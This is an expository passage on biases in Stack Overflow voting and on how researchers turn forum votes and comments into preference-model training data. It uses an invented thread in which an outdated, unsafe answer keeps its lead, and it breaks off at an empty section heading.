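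Stack Overflow made a better test possible in August 2009, when it stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, compared votes on pairs of tied answers before and after the change. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. An earlier analysis of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it combined pages with few answers and pages with many.

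The 30% understates the advantage of coming first, because random order also puts the older answer first half the time. On pages with 15 answers, the older of the two got about 45% of the votes when it came first and about 35% in random order. The 35% is the average of its shares in first and second place, so it must have got about 25% when it came second, and coming first nearly doubled its share.

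These figures give a rough idea of how much better an answer has to be to overcome a lower place. Assume that first place multiplies an answer's odds of getting the vote by some factor m, second place divides them by m, and r is the older answer's odds on equal terms. Then

r × m = 0.45/0.55 and r/m = 0.25/0.75

Dividing the first equation by the second gives m² ≈ 2.45, so m is about 1.57. An answer in second place gains on the one above it only if it would win more than m/(1 + m), or about 61%, of the votes on equal terms, so an answer that would win 55% falls further behind.

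With this handicap, if B deserved 80% of the votes it would get about 72%. It would then take about 60 more votes, divided between the two answers, for B to overtake A, compared with about 44 on equal terms. On a page with only two answers the handicap is probably smaller, because the effect grew with the number of answers. (The older answer also got less than half of the votes even from first place. Perhaps the newer one was often better, having reached the same score in less time.)

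The same researchers also ran an experiment in which they randomized the order of the answers. They paid 498 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to pick the most correct answer to each of ten questions about English. One group also saw made-up scores, with the highest at the top, and believed they came from earlier participants. This group picked the first of two answers 58% of the time, and one of the top four of eight answers 68% of the time. If position had no effect, both figures would be about 50%. Without scores, people still favored the top of a list of eight but preferred the second of two answers, which the researchers could not explain.

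They then compared the group that saw scores with real voters on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. When there were two answers, the real voters split their votes between first and second place in almost the same proportions as the paid participants, even though real scores presumably partly reflect quality. With eight answers, the real voters favored the top one more strongly than the participants did, so quality could have mattered more there. None of this involved code, and someone who tries two answers and sees one of them crash has a good reason to ignore their order.

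### Whether earlier votes sway later ones

An early upvote moves an answer up the page and shows the next reader that somebody liked it. In *Social Influence Bias*, an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave new comments on a news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The extra upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Other users tended to correct the extra downvote, so it had no lasting effect.

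In the Mechanical Turk experiment, by contrast, the made-up scores had no significant effect on what people chose once Burghardt and colleagues accounted for position. People may rely less on others when looking for a correct answer than when deciding whether they agree with a comment on the news, which is largely a matter of opinion. But the answer with the highest score was always at the top, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the effects of score and position.

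Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, estimated both effects on three Stack Exchange sites. They left out Stack Overflow because it is much larger than the others. They treated the first 5% of the votes on a question's answers as early, and asked how an answer's early votes and the position those votes gave it affected its later votes. A simple regression can't isolate these effects, because a good answer attracts votes both early and late.

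They therefore used instrumental variables, as economists often do when they can't run an experiment. These variables must affect an answer's early votes and position but have no other connection with its later votes. Dev and colleagues chose how soon the answer arrived and whether it was the first, second or third. They used these to predict early votes and position, then tested how well the predictions explained the later votes. The table shows their estimates of the two effects, with larger numbers meaning stronger effects.

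| Site | Early votes, simple regression | Early votes, with the instrument | Position, simple regression | Position, with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The numbers are safer to compare with each other than to read as votes gained, because Dev and colleagues put counts on a logarithmic scale in at least some of their models. (They also number positions from 1 at the top, so a positive effect would normally mean that lower answers did better. Presumably they reversed the scale.)

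On all three sites, the instrument roughly halved the estimated effect of early votes. So about half of the apparent herding in the simple regression probably reflects quality, or something else that early and late voters both noticed. The rest is substantial. Both effects were strongest on Super User, the site most like Stack Overflow. When Dev and colleagues counted the first 30% of votes as early instead of the first 5%, the estimates fell, which they take as a sign that the first few votes matter most. The estimates would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because a longer early period leaves fewer later votes to influence.

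The method assumes that timing affects later votes only through early votes and position, which no one can test directly. This assumption is doubtful for software. B arrived two years late because the library had changed, and its author could first read A and the warning under it. If late answers are often better for such reasons, the method will understate the advantage of early votes. But experienced members also tend to answer first, which would push the estimate the other way. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the author's reputation, but this only partly solves the problem.

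They also looked at the author's standing, this time using the popularity of the questions the author had previously answered as the instrument. Reputation score had only a small effect on votes. Badges had a larger effect, and gold badges, the rarest, had two to three times the effect of silver or bronze.

The accepted mark also seems to attract votes. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it, especially when there were many answers to read. In those years the site also moved the accepted answer to the top, so part of the effect may come from the position rather than the mark. Their model included page order as a separate feature, but it is unclear whether that order reflected the move.

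### Does the score predict acceptance?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether votes influence which answers askers accept. Burghardt and colleagues found that an answer's place on the page, which normally depends on its score, mattered more to askers than to voters. Omondiagbe and colleagues concluded that votes "did not influence" whether an answer was acceptable.

Omondiagbe and colleagues trained two kinds of model to tell accepted answers from the rest, using 14 features of each answer. Their data was 249,588 answers to Java and JavaScript questions from 2014 to 2016, of which 88,607 were accepted. Every question had at least two answers, one of them accepted. Code length had the largest weight in both models, at 0.234 and 0.153. The answer's score ranked around the middle, with weights of 0.052 and 0.047. These weights are small but not zero, so it is too strong to say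 that the score did not influence acceptance.

The studies probably disagree mainly because they measured votes differently. Omondiagbe and colleagues gave their models the raw score, but an answer with a score of 3 may be the most popular on a quiet page and the least popular on a busy one. Burghardt and colleagues used the answer's place among the other answers on its page. This is much closer to the decision askers face, since they choose between the answers on one page.

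It also matters when the votes were counted. Burghardt and colleagues reconstructed the page as it was just before the asker accepted an answer. Omondiagbe and colleagues meant to exclude anything that happened after acceptance, but they took their scores from a public archive of September 2016, which appears to give the total up to that date. Many of those votes could have been cast after the asker accepted an answer, and some because of it.

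Their models were also not very accurate. The better one had a reported accuracy of 71.7%, while calling every answer unaccepted would have been right 64.5% of the time. A feature's low weight in such a model is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter. So the two results are compatible. Answers placed high on the page are more likely to be accepted, but a high raw score alone is little evidence of acceptance. It is still unclear whether askers copy the voters or simply agree with them.

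### Votes and correctness

The studies so far explain what people choose, but none checked whether the answers were right. Mengsu Chen and colleagues did this for security in *How Reliable Is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, published in 2019. They collected Stack Overflow answers with security-related code and classified 785 as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Even among answers from the site's high-reputation "trusted users", 34% were insecure.

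Insecure answers may have scored higher because more people saw them. They averaged 36,508 views, compared with 18,713 for secure answers. Dividing average score by average views gives about 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones, so views explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. Even if they explained all of it, choosing the answer with the higher score would not have protected a reader from insecure code.

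Security flaws are particularly hard for voters to spot because insecure code usually does what the asker wanted, and running it doesn't reveal the problem. Under version 3, for example, Answer A loads the settings file correctly unless somebody has hidden an attack in it. Votes should be a much better guide to mistakes like a misspelled function name, which gives an error message to everyone who tries the answer. The results of Chen and colleagues therefore don't show that scores are useless in general.

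Condorcet's jury theorem describes how the reliability of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of each voter. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers. A majority of 11 voters will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if a hidden flaw in the better answer lowers each voter's chance to 40%, the majority of 101 will be right only about 2% of the time, so adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. Votes that copy earlier ones add little in either case, and a score of 30 may reflect far fewer than 30 separate opinions. These problems also affect preference models trained on votes.

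Still, there are good reasons to prefer the score to the accepted mark. Some voters have run the code, on more machines and with more versions than any one asker could try. Voters also lose a point of reputation when they downvote an answer, which discourages careless downvotes. Burghardt and colleagues found that features such as page order predicted askers' choices better than they predicted voters' choices before an answer was accepted. They suggest that the most upvoted answer may therefore be a better standard of quality than the accepted one. One of their explanations is that voters needed some reputation to vote and so had more experience. The free votes that Stack Overflow announced in November 2025 weaken that argument for newer scores.

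People also seem to agree somewhat about answers once the effect of position is removed. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Burghardt and colleagues averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions where it had appeared, then compared the popularity of the same pairs of answers when people saw only those two and when they saw eight. The rank correlation was 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them. So readers do respond to something in the text, although they could all be making the same mistake.

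Finally, readers can keep voting for years. The asker in the invented thread chose an answer within an hour and may never return to the page, but every programmer who now arrives with version 3 can vote for B. However, A keeps its old upvotes, and most of these programmers will read A first.

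## Turning forum votes into training data

Votes depend partly on an answer's age and its place on the page, but there are millions of them and they cost nothing to collect, so AI developers have trained on them directly. They turn each thread into preference pairs, which discards most of the other information on the page.

### From votes to a label

Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million training pairs from the public archive of Stack Exchange. They first gave every answer a number:

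log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total gets a score of −1 instead. The paper uses the word "upvotes", but this presumably means upvotes minus downvotes, since a plain count can't be negative. For each question, the researchers picked two answers with different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions where no two answers differed in score.

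In the invented thread, Answer A has 30 upvotes. The base-2 logarithm of 31 is 4.95, which rounds to 5, and the accepted mark raises A's score to 6. Answer B has 5 upvotes, and the logarithm of 6 is 2.58, so its score rounds to 3. A is therefore labeled the better answer, and a model trained on this pair learns to prefer the unsafe line to the safe one.

Because of the logarithm, each further point takes about twice as many votes as the last. The accepted mark is worth one point, so it counts for about as much as doubling an answer's votes. B would need 45 upvotes to tie with A and 90 to beat it. If nobody had accepted A, B could win with 45. Rounding also removes many comparisons between answers with similar vote totals. Every total from 5 to 10 becomes a 3, so answers with 5 and 10 upvotes never form a pair.

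The training example contains the question, the two answers and the label. It omits the comment about version 3, which is the only text on the page that explains what is wrong with A. It also omits the dates, so the model can't learn that A's votes may have come from people using version 2. This second omission is avoidable, because it is possible to work out when votes were cast, as Burghardt and colleagues did when they reconstructed what each voter saw.

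Edits are also lost, though less obviously. If someone repaired A tomorrow, its 30 votes would count toward code that the voters never saw. A pair made after the repair would rank a safe answer first, but only by luck. Nobody recorded why people voted, either. One voter may have run the line, another may have liked that it was short, and a third may have read only the first answer.

Askell and colleagues also used edits from Wikipedia, which keeps every version of its pages. Editors there often note that they are undoing suspected vandalism. The researchers took the affected section before and after such a repair and labeled the restored version as better, which gave them another 1.4 million pairs. These labels are closer to corrections than votes are, because they come from people who found a fault and removed it. But vandalism is usually much easier to spot than a line of code that has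 become unsafe.

Training on votes was a middle stage. Before using the resulting preference models to reward an assistant, the researchers trained them on a much smaller set of comparisons made for the task at hand. With only 500 such comparisons, the middle stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It helped even on tasks that have little to do with forums, such as judging summaries of articles.

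It worked better still when they split each pair into two separate training examples, one labelling the first answer good and the other labelling the second bad. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average with 500 comparisons in the final stage, and by about 2 with 5,000. They suggest that a model that has learned a detailed ranking from votes may have to unlearn it for the next task. In the invented thread, however, the split makes the label harsher, because the model would learn that B is bad even though it has no downvotes.

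### What the model learns from a pair

The earlier formula for the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is called the Bradley-Terry model. To train with it, developers need a loss, a quantity that is large when the model's prediction is bad and that training tries to reduce. If r(better) and r(worse) are the numbers for the two answers, the loss for a pair is

L = log(1 + e^(r(worse) − r(better)))

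The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model gives both answers the same number, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the better answer's number is 3 higher, and rises to 3.05 if it is 3 lower.

The strength of a pair's push on the model is proportional to the probability the model gives to the opposite label, so surprising labels push harder. Suppose a model has learned from other text that A's line is dangerous, and puts B ahead by 3. It gives the label favoring A only a 5% chance, so the push towards A is 95% of the maximum. For a model that already preferred A by 3, the push would be only 5% of the maximum. The mislabeled pair therefore has the most influence on the models that understand the problem best.

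*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, points out that adding the same amount to the numbers of all answers to a question leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones. If every answer in a thread is wrong, the most popular one is still labeled better, and no vote on that page can correct the model.

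### Fifteen million pairs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested how well models learn from votes at large scale. The group, mostly from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Their labeling rule is simpler than the earlier one: they subtract downvotes from upvotes and count acceptance as one more upvote. A would score 31 and B would score 5, so the label is the same as under the earlier rule, but B would need a score of only 32 to reverse it.

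They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows how often each model picked the better of two answers on three test sets, where guessing would give about 50%. In a separate comparison of Stack Exchange sites, they trained on Stack Overflow and the mathematics site alone.

| Source of the pairs | Answers that people preferred | Answers checked for correctness | RM-Bench, a mixed test of errors, code, math and safety |
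|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 60.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 72.5% |
| Stack Overflow only | 63.3% | 63.0% | 74.9% |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% |

Stack Exchange data gave the best results of the three forums on all of these tests. Wang and colleagues think the site's stricter moderation may be one reason. The model trained only on mathematics did about as well as the others, so models seem to learn something from votes that is more general than facts about particular subjects.

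They then trained on the full set and found that error detection improved steadily at every model size as the models saw more pairs. The three tests compared a sound answer with one that had a planted factual error, one that was well written but incomplete, or one that was well written but off topic. Accuracy reached about 90% on two of them.

On questions with checkable answers, such as programming, mathematics and graduate-level science, the result depended on the model's size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six.

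This is the best evidence that votes carry information about correctness. If voters had only rewarded confident or attractive answers, training on more votes should not have made a model better at finding wrong ones. But some of the knowledge must have come from pretraining, since a mathematics forum doesn't teach a model to find bugs. The votes probably trained the models to favor correct answers, and the larger models had already learned enough to recognize them. A large model might therefore learn from thousands of other threads to prefer B, despite the wrong label in this one. The tests can't show whether it would, because the correctness of their answers never changes, whereas A became wrong when the software changed.

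But on subjective tests, where the right choice is the answer that people or another model liked better, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose. Wang and colleagues think a conflict over style is partly responsible. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. A model picked the preferred forum answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose when the preferred answer was shorter and stayed roughly level when it was longer. Some of the subjective tests favored long answers, so a model that no longer did lost points.

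The human judgments in these tests were also sometimes wrong. In one example, a user asked whether a + c divides b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The rater chose a false proof that it does and rejected an answer with a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The forum-trained model scored the counterexample at 0.76 and the false proof at −1.84. Wang and colleagues picked this case to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

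As in the 2021 work, votes were most useful as a first stage of training. When the largest model was then trained on about 7,000 careful human comparisons, starting from the forum-trained version raised its accuracy on one test of code from 60.8% to 69.3%. With about 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy on the same test only from 72.2% to 73.5%, so votes are less useful to a developer who has plenty of good comparisons.

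Wang and colleagues add that much of the reward developers use for mathematics and code now comes from fixed rules, such as whether the final answer matches. Developers still need preference models mainly for subjective qualities, where more votes didn't help.

### Noisy labels

Wang and colleagues tried to improve such data by removing doubtful pairs. They scored each pair again with an existing reward model and kept only those where its ranking matched the votes. This raised accuracy on the checked answers from 57.7% to 62.9% for Quora, but only from 62.1% to 64.1% for Stack Exchange.

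They also trained models on the pairs that the filter had removed, leaving the forum's labels unchanged. These models picked the correct answer only about 35% of the time. Random labels would have given about 50%, so the forum's labels were worse than random as measured by the tests. Wang and colleagues treat these labels as real human preferences that a model should learn to reconcile with the rest. That is reasonable for questions of taste, but a preference for the wrong answer is of little use to a programmer asking for working code.

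But part of the result follows from the method. The filtering model was right about 73% of the time on these tests, and a model trained only on cases where the votes contradicted the filtering model would learn to contradict it too. So we can't tell from the experiment how many of the removed labels were mistaken.

More data doesn't always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on almost all the popular public preference datasets combined did worse than one trained on a carefully selected mixture. A less drastic option than deleting pairs is to weight some more heavily, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does for preference data from mixed sources. Both approaches require deciding what counts as a good label, and if another model is used to decide, its blind spots enter the data.

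### When upvotes are not enough

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) got a much less encouraging result. They trained a small model (220 million parameters) on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, then tested whether it could find a question's most upvoted answer in a list that also contained about 40 answers to similar questions.

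The measure of success was mean reciprocal rank. A model gets 1 point for a question if it ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The score is the average over all questions, here multiplied by 100. A model that ranked the right answer first, second and fourth on three questions would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 × 100, or about 58.

The model trained only on upvotes scored 31.2, equivalent to ranking the right answer slightly below third every time. Random order would score about 10, and putting the longest answer first scored 15.0. Rosset and colleagues then added training pairs that ranked any answer to the question above an answer to a similar question, and the score rose to 64.3. They favoured popular answers when picking from the similar questions, so that the model couldn't rank them lower just for being short or badly written and had to rely on whether they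 fitted the question.

The first model probably failed because it was trained on few answers that don't address the question. Each of its training pairs came from a single thread, and nearly everyone who answers a question on Stack Exchange at least tries to answer it. Votes may still reflect quality despite this failure. The second model's higher score doesn't show that it is better at finding correct answers, because the "right" answer in this test is the one with the most votes.

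The models in *WorldPM* learned to reject off-topic answers without any such pairs, which may be partly because they were larger and had far more data. Size alone can't explain it, because a public 7-billion-parameter model trained on Stack Exchange scored only 26.8 on the test of Rosset and colleagues. The two tests also differ in difficulty. A model that ranks the right answer above any given off-topic answer 90% of the time does well when it compares two answers, but with 40 off-topic answers it will rank an average of four above the right one.

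Rosset and colleagues also wanted to train their model to favor true answers, which upvotes reward only indirectly. They had ChatGPT write an answer using web search results. A language model then split the answer into separate claims, made each one false but believable, and joined them into fluent text. The false version was paired with the original as the worse answer. Since both versions cover the same ground in a similar style, the model has to learn to tell them apart by their claims. This method also records where each error is and what kind it is, information that a forum downvote lacks. But the errors a language model invents may be quite different from the mistakes programmers make, and it would be hard to invent an error such as recommending a line of code that was safe only until version 3.

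Adding these pairs barely changed the ranking score, which fell from 65.5 to 65.3. This is unsurprising because the score measures agreement with voters. A second test used pairs of answers that language models wrote to 500 difficult questions, and at least three people judged each pair. The table shows how often each preference model agreed with the majority of a pair's judges. Choosing at random would give 50%.

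| Training pairs | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Also off-topic answers | 34.2% |
| Also answers written with and without search results | 56.5% |
| Also false claims and answers based on irrelevant sources | 65.9% |
| Also combinations of the two most upvoted answers | 66.8% |

The off-topic pairs, which had doubled the ranking score, did not help here. The model needed examples of answers written by language models, which differ in style from forum answers, because a preference model used to train an assistant mostly scores model-written text. The false claims were added together with another type of pair, so the table doesn't isolate their contribution.

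### Keeping more of the thread

Several groups have tried to lose less information when they turn a thread into training data. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering*, wanted to use the disagreement between the asker and the voters. They gave each answer a score for it:

s = (v − v_accepted − mean) / standard deviation

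v is the answer's vote count, v_accepted is the accepted answer's vote count, and the mean and standard deviation cover all answers to the question. In the invented thread, the mean is 17.5 and the standard deviation is 12.5, so A gets −1.4 and B gets −3.4.

The asker's choice doesn't affect the order of the answers under this score, because the accepted answer's votes are subtracted from every answer. If the asker had accepted B instead, A would score 0.6 and B −1.4, and A would still lead by 2. Yang and colleagues combine this score with a second one based on votes and a third in which a language model rates the text. Preference training uses only the final order, so the accepted mark has no influence there. It matters only in an earlier stage, where the model learns to imitate accepted answers with more than 100 votes.

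They deal with outdated answers separately. When their model answers a question, they also give it the most similar question and its answer from a stored collection as an example. This can help if the stored answer uses newer functions, but the method selects by similarity rather than date, so in the invented case it could well retrieve A.

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, keep the number of votes. Instead of telling the model that one answer is certainly better, they give it a target probability. If the two answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the target is

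(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c, which is 1 in the paper's examples, keeps small numbers of votes from counting too much. A pair of answers with 101 and 9 votes gets a target of 0.91, while a pair with 15 and 14 gets 0.52. For A and B, the target is 31/37, or 0.84. Training therefore stops pushing the answers apart once A's score is about 1.6 higher than B's. With an ordinary label, training would keep pushing them apart indefinitely, but more and more weakly.

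Cho and colleagues tested this on Reddit data with a method that trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model. A language model then compared the assistant's answers from before and after this training. With LLaMA 7B as the assistant, using the vote counts raised the share of forum questions on which the newly trained version won from 42% to 52%. Most of that gain may not come from the votes, because a simpler method that ignores the counts and assumes a fixed 30% of labels are wrong reached 48%. With Pythia 2.8B, the vote counts raised the share by only half a percentage point.

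Rosset and colleagues also used the size of the lead, requiring a larger gap between the model's numbers for the two answers when the ratio of votes was higher. But in *WorldPM*, pairs that differed by only one or two votes trained a model about as well as pairs that differed by eleven or more, so the size of a lead may add little once there are many pairs. A formula like the one in *VPO* also treats each vote as a separate opinion formed by comparing both answers, but many of A's voters couldn't have compared them because B hadn't been posted yet.

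Dates would help with this. If only 2 of A's 30 votes had come after B appeared, counting votes from that day on would give A a target of 3/9, and the label would favor B. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses dates more simply. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), it labels one Reddit comment as better than another if the first was posted later and still has the higher score. A's lead over B would not count under this rule, since A had two more years to collect votes. The thread would produce no pair until B overtook A, which avoids the wrong label but means the model learns nothing from the thread before then.

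### Newer datasets

Work from 2026 has moved towards separating different kinds of judgment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 2.8 million texts, from jokes to mathematical proofs, with 42 prediction tasks. For Stack Overflow, it has separate tasks for accepted answers, votes and bounties (reputation points that a member offers for a good answer). A model can therefore learn that the asker chose one answer and the voters another, without a formula that merges the two judgments.

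The researchers also tried to recover the unrecorded reasons for people's choices. They used computer programs and language models to search for criteria that predict the choices, and compared these criteria with a model trained directly on the texts and choices. On the software tasks, the criteria fell 8% to 28% short of the directly trained model, even after the researchers allowed for criteria the search had missed. Across all fields, community votes were the hardest kind of judgment to put into words. So a developer could probably reconstruct a good part of what voters reward, but a criterion such as "the answer is long" might predict votes quite well without being the reason anyone voted.

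Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built most of the code data for *Themis* without votes. They collected more than 350,000 pairs, largely from changes to shared code that programmers had made and a project had accepted. Each pair belongs to one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. A reward model trained on these pairs can score the same code separately on each criterion. It could rate one piece of code above another for readability but below it for security. A single vote total can't express that difference. As with the Wikipedia pairs, the label comes from someone who replaced one version with another.

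Researchers have mostly used comments differently. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (2026), for instance, uses language models to revise Stack Overflow answers in response to the comments under them.

The table below lists what the two large vote-based datasets keep from a forum thread, and where other work has kept more.

| Forum signal | Askell and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Other work |
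|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Score | Partly kept: order only, after rounding | Partly kept: order only | Cho and colleagues keep the vote counts, Rosset and colleagues the ratio |
| Accepted mark | Partly kept: worth about a doubling of votes | Partly kept: worth one vote | Spangher and colleagues keep it as a separate label |
| Dates of the answers | Dropped | Dropped | Stanford Human Preferences uses their order |
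| Dates of the votes | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Comments | Dropped | Dropped | Models use them to revise answers |
| Edits | Dropped for the forum, partly kept for Wikipedia | Dropped | Paul and colleagues use changes to shared code |
| Author's reputation | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reasons for votes | Never recorded | Never recorded | Spangher and colleagues partly reconstruct them |

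## Comments that report errors

Datasets built from votes leave out the comments under an answer, which often contain the only explanation of what is wrong with it. A downvote on Answer A would only lower its score from 30 to 29, while the comment under it identifies the unsafe line, the danger and the first version affected. Readers on version 3 therefore know what to replace and why, and those still on version 2 know to be careful when they upgrade.

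AI developers have tried to get similar help from critic models, which write comments on faults in another model's answers. They trained one early critic mostly on forum comments, and later ones on errors that people or programs had deliberately inserted.

### What people write under answers

In *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied the 32.3 million comments posted under answers by August 2017. About half of all answers had at least one comment. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 3,000 comments and gave each one or more labels for what it did. The largest group, 37.7%, added something, such as a clarification or another solution. Another 19.7% asked for information, 17.4% praised the answer, 17.3% pointed out a weakness and 5.9% offered an improvement.

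The researchers counted 75.6% of the comments as informative, but that includes every follow-up question, so the share that report errors is lower. Only 31 of the 3,000 comments reported that an answer was obsolete, as the one under A does. At that rate, the whole site would still have about 330,000 such comments, though an estimate based on 31 comments is rough.

On accepted answers, 77.1% of comments were posted after the asker had accepted the answer. Many of these were still early, since askers usually accept within a day, and more than half of all comments were posted within a day of the answer. The share of comments that were informative rose from 70.8% on the first day to 81.0% after a year.

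Askers and answerers wrote about three quarters of the comments overall, but after the first month most came from people who had posted neither the question nor the answer. Commenters who pointed out weaknesses had a median reputation of 465, compared with about 1,340 for those who offered improvements. So newer members seem to report many of the faults, while more experienced ones suggest the improvements.

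A comment that corrects an answer can score higher than the answer itself. In one thread, the asker accepted an answer in July 2010, and in March 2013 someone posted a comment correcting it. By the time of the study, the comment had a score of 1,135 and the answer had 376. A reader who copied the code without looking below it would have missed the correction. When the researchers asked 22 people whether they read comments on the site, nine said occasionally and one said never.

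### Which comments readers see

In 2017, Stack Overflow showed at most five comments under an answer. It ranked comments by score, with the oldest first in a tie. Readers had to click a link to see the rest, which Google did not index. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, another 2019 study by the same four researchers, counted 4.4 million hidden comments under 1.3 million answers. Only about 6% of answers had hidden comments, but those answers were on popular pages and accounted for about 30% of views.

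Ranking comments by score only works if people vote, but 87.7% of comments had a score of 0. Under 97.3% of the answers with hidden comments, at least one hidden comment had the same score as a visible one but had been posted later. The researchers read 384 hidden and 384 visible comments and found that 72.9% of the hidden ones were informative, almost the same share as the 75.3% of visible ones.

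If five people had left thank-you comments on Answer A in the first week, the warning about version 3 would have been the sixth comment and therefore hidden. One upvote could have moved it to the top, but only readers who had clicked the link to show hidden comments could have upvoted it.

The researchers also searched the comments under these answers for words that suggest a warning. The site had hidden 42.5% of those containing "obsolete" or "outdate", 38.9% of those with "vulnerable" and 36.7% of those with "error". They argue that the rule is much more likely to hide notices of obsolescence, because these tend to come late. However, it hid 40.5% of all comments under the same answers, only two percentage points less than for comments containing "obsolete" or "outdate". The rule hid warnings about as often as other comments, which is a poor result for a system meant to bring useful comments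 to the top.

Swapping some visible comments with hidden ones might have helped. The researchers looked at cases where a visible comment of under 50 characters had the same score as a longer hidden one. In these cases, 51.3% of the shortest visible comments were praise or irrelevant, against 15.9% of the longest hidden ones, so the researchers suggest swapping the two. Stack Overflow has since let all registered users upvote comments, which could also reduce the number of ties.

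### Matching comments with edits

When a comment leads someone to change the code, the thread contains a fault, an explanation and a repair. Such threads would be useful for training or for tools that suggest fixes, but Stack Overflow does not record which comment led to which edit. Tang and Nadi (2020), in *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to recommend code maintenance changes*, wrote a program to match comments with the edits they prompted.

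The program first collects the code terms in a comment, such as the names of functions. It then goes through the later edits in order, listing the code terms that each one added or removed. If one of these is at least 90% similar to a term in the comment, the program pairs the comment with that edit and stops. For example, if someone wrote "use load_safe() instead" under A and a later edit added load_safe(), the program would pair the two. It would find no pair for the warning in the invented thread, because nobody has edited A.

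Tang and Nadi tested the program on 100 answers, in which they had identified by hand 194 comments that caused an edit. The program found 32% of these, and 70% of the pairs it reported were correct. Pairing each comment with the next edit, regardless of content, found 60%, but only 32% of those pairs were correct. The program missed many comments because they described a problem in ordinary words. Tang and Nadi accepted these misses because the site has enough comments for a careful method to produce plenty of pairs.

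They ran it on answers about Java, JavaScript, Android, Python and PHP, and it found 248,399 pairs. They read 1,910 of them and confirmed 1,482, or 78%. They sorted these by type using Zhang and colleagues' labels, so the two studies can be compared. The last column of the table gives the share of each type that would be useful outside its original thread.

| What the comment does | Share of all comments (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of confirmed pairs (Tang and Nadi) | Useful elsewhere |
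|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an error in the code | 4.6% | 34% | 27% |
| Requests more information | 4.9% | 16% | 1% |
| Gives a correction | 5.1% | 13% | 67% |
| Disagrees with the answer | 3.7% | 12% | 2% |
| Asks for clarification | 14.9% | 10% | 11% |
| Points out a flaw or limitation | 7.9% | 5% | 59% |
| Offers another solution | 9.8% | 5% | 48% |
| Extends the answer to other cases | 0.8% | 2% | 59% |
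| Says the answer is obsolete | 1.0% | 0.6% | 67% |

Errors and corrections make up almost half of the pairs but only about a tenth of all comments. People probably respond to such comments more than to others, but the method exaggerates the difference. Someone reporting an error is likely to quote the code or the error message, which gives the program something to match.

A pair counted as useful if the edit changed existing code and the comment made sense without the rest of the thread. Only 396 pairs, or 27%, met both conditions. Often the answerer had left the old code alone and added a second version below it, so there was no faulty version to compare with the new one. Other comments were too specific to one person's problem. The figure for errors is low because a comment like "I tried it and got this exception" can be very helpful to the answerer but doesn't tell another programmer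 what to change. Corrections were more useful because they usually name the replacement.

Tang and Nadi found 396 useful pairs among the 1,910 they read, or 21%, which suggests that the full set contains about 50,000. Very few of these would be about obsolete code, since Tang and Nadi confirmed only nine such pairs. They also picked 15 pairs, looked for active projects that still contained the old code, and proposed the change with the comment as the explanation. Maintainers accepted ten of the proposals and rejected three, one of them because the project had been abandoned. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it shows that some forum comments can persuade programmers who have never seen the thread.

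### A critic trained on forum comments

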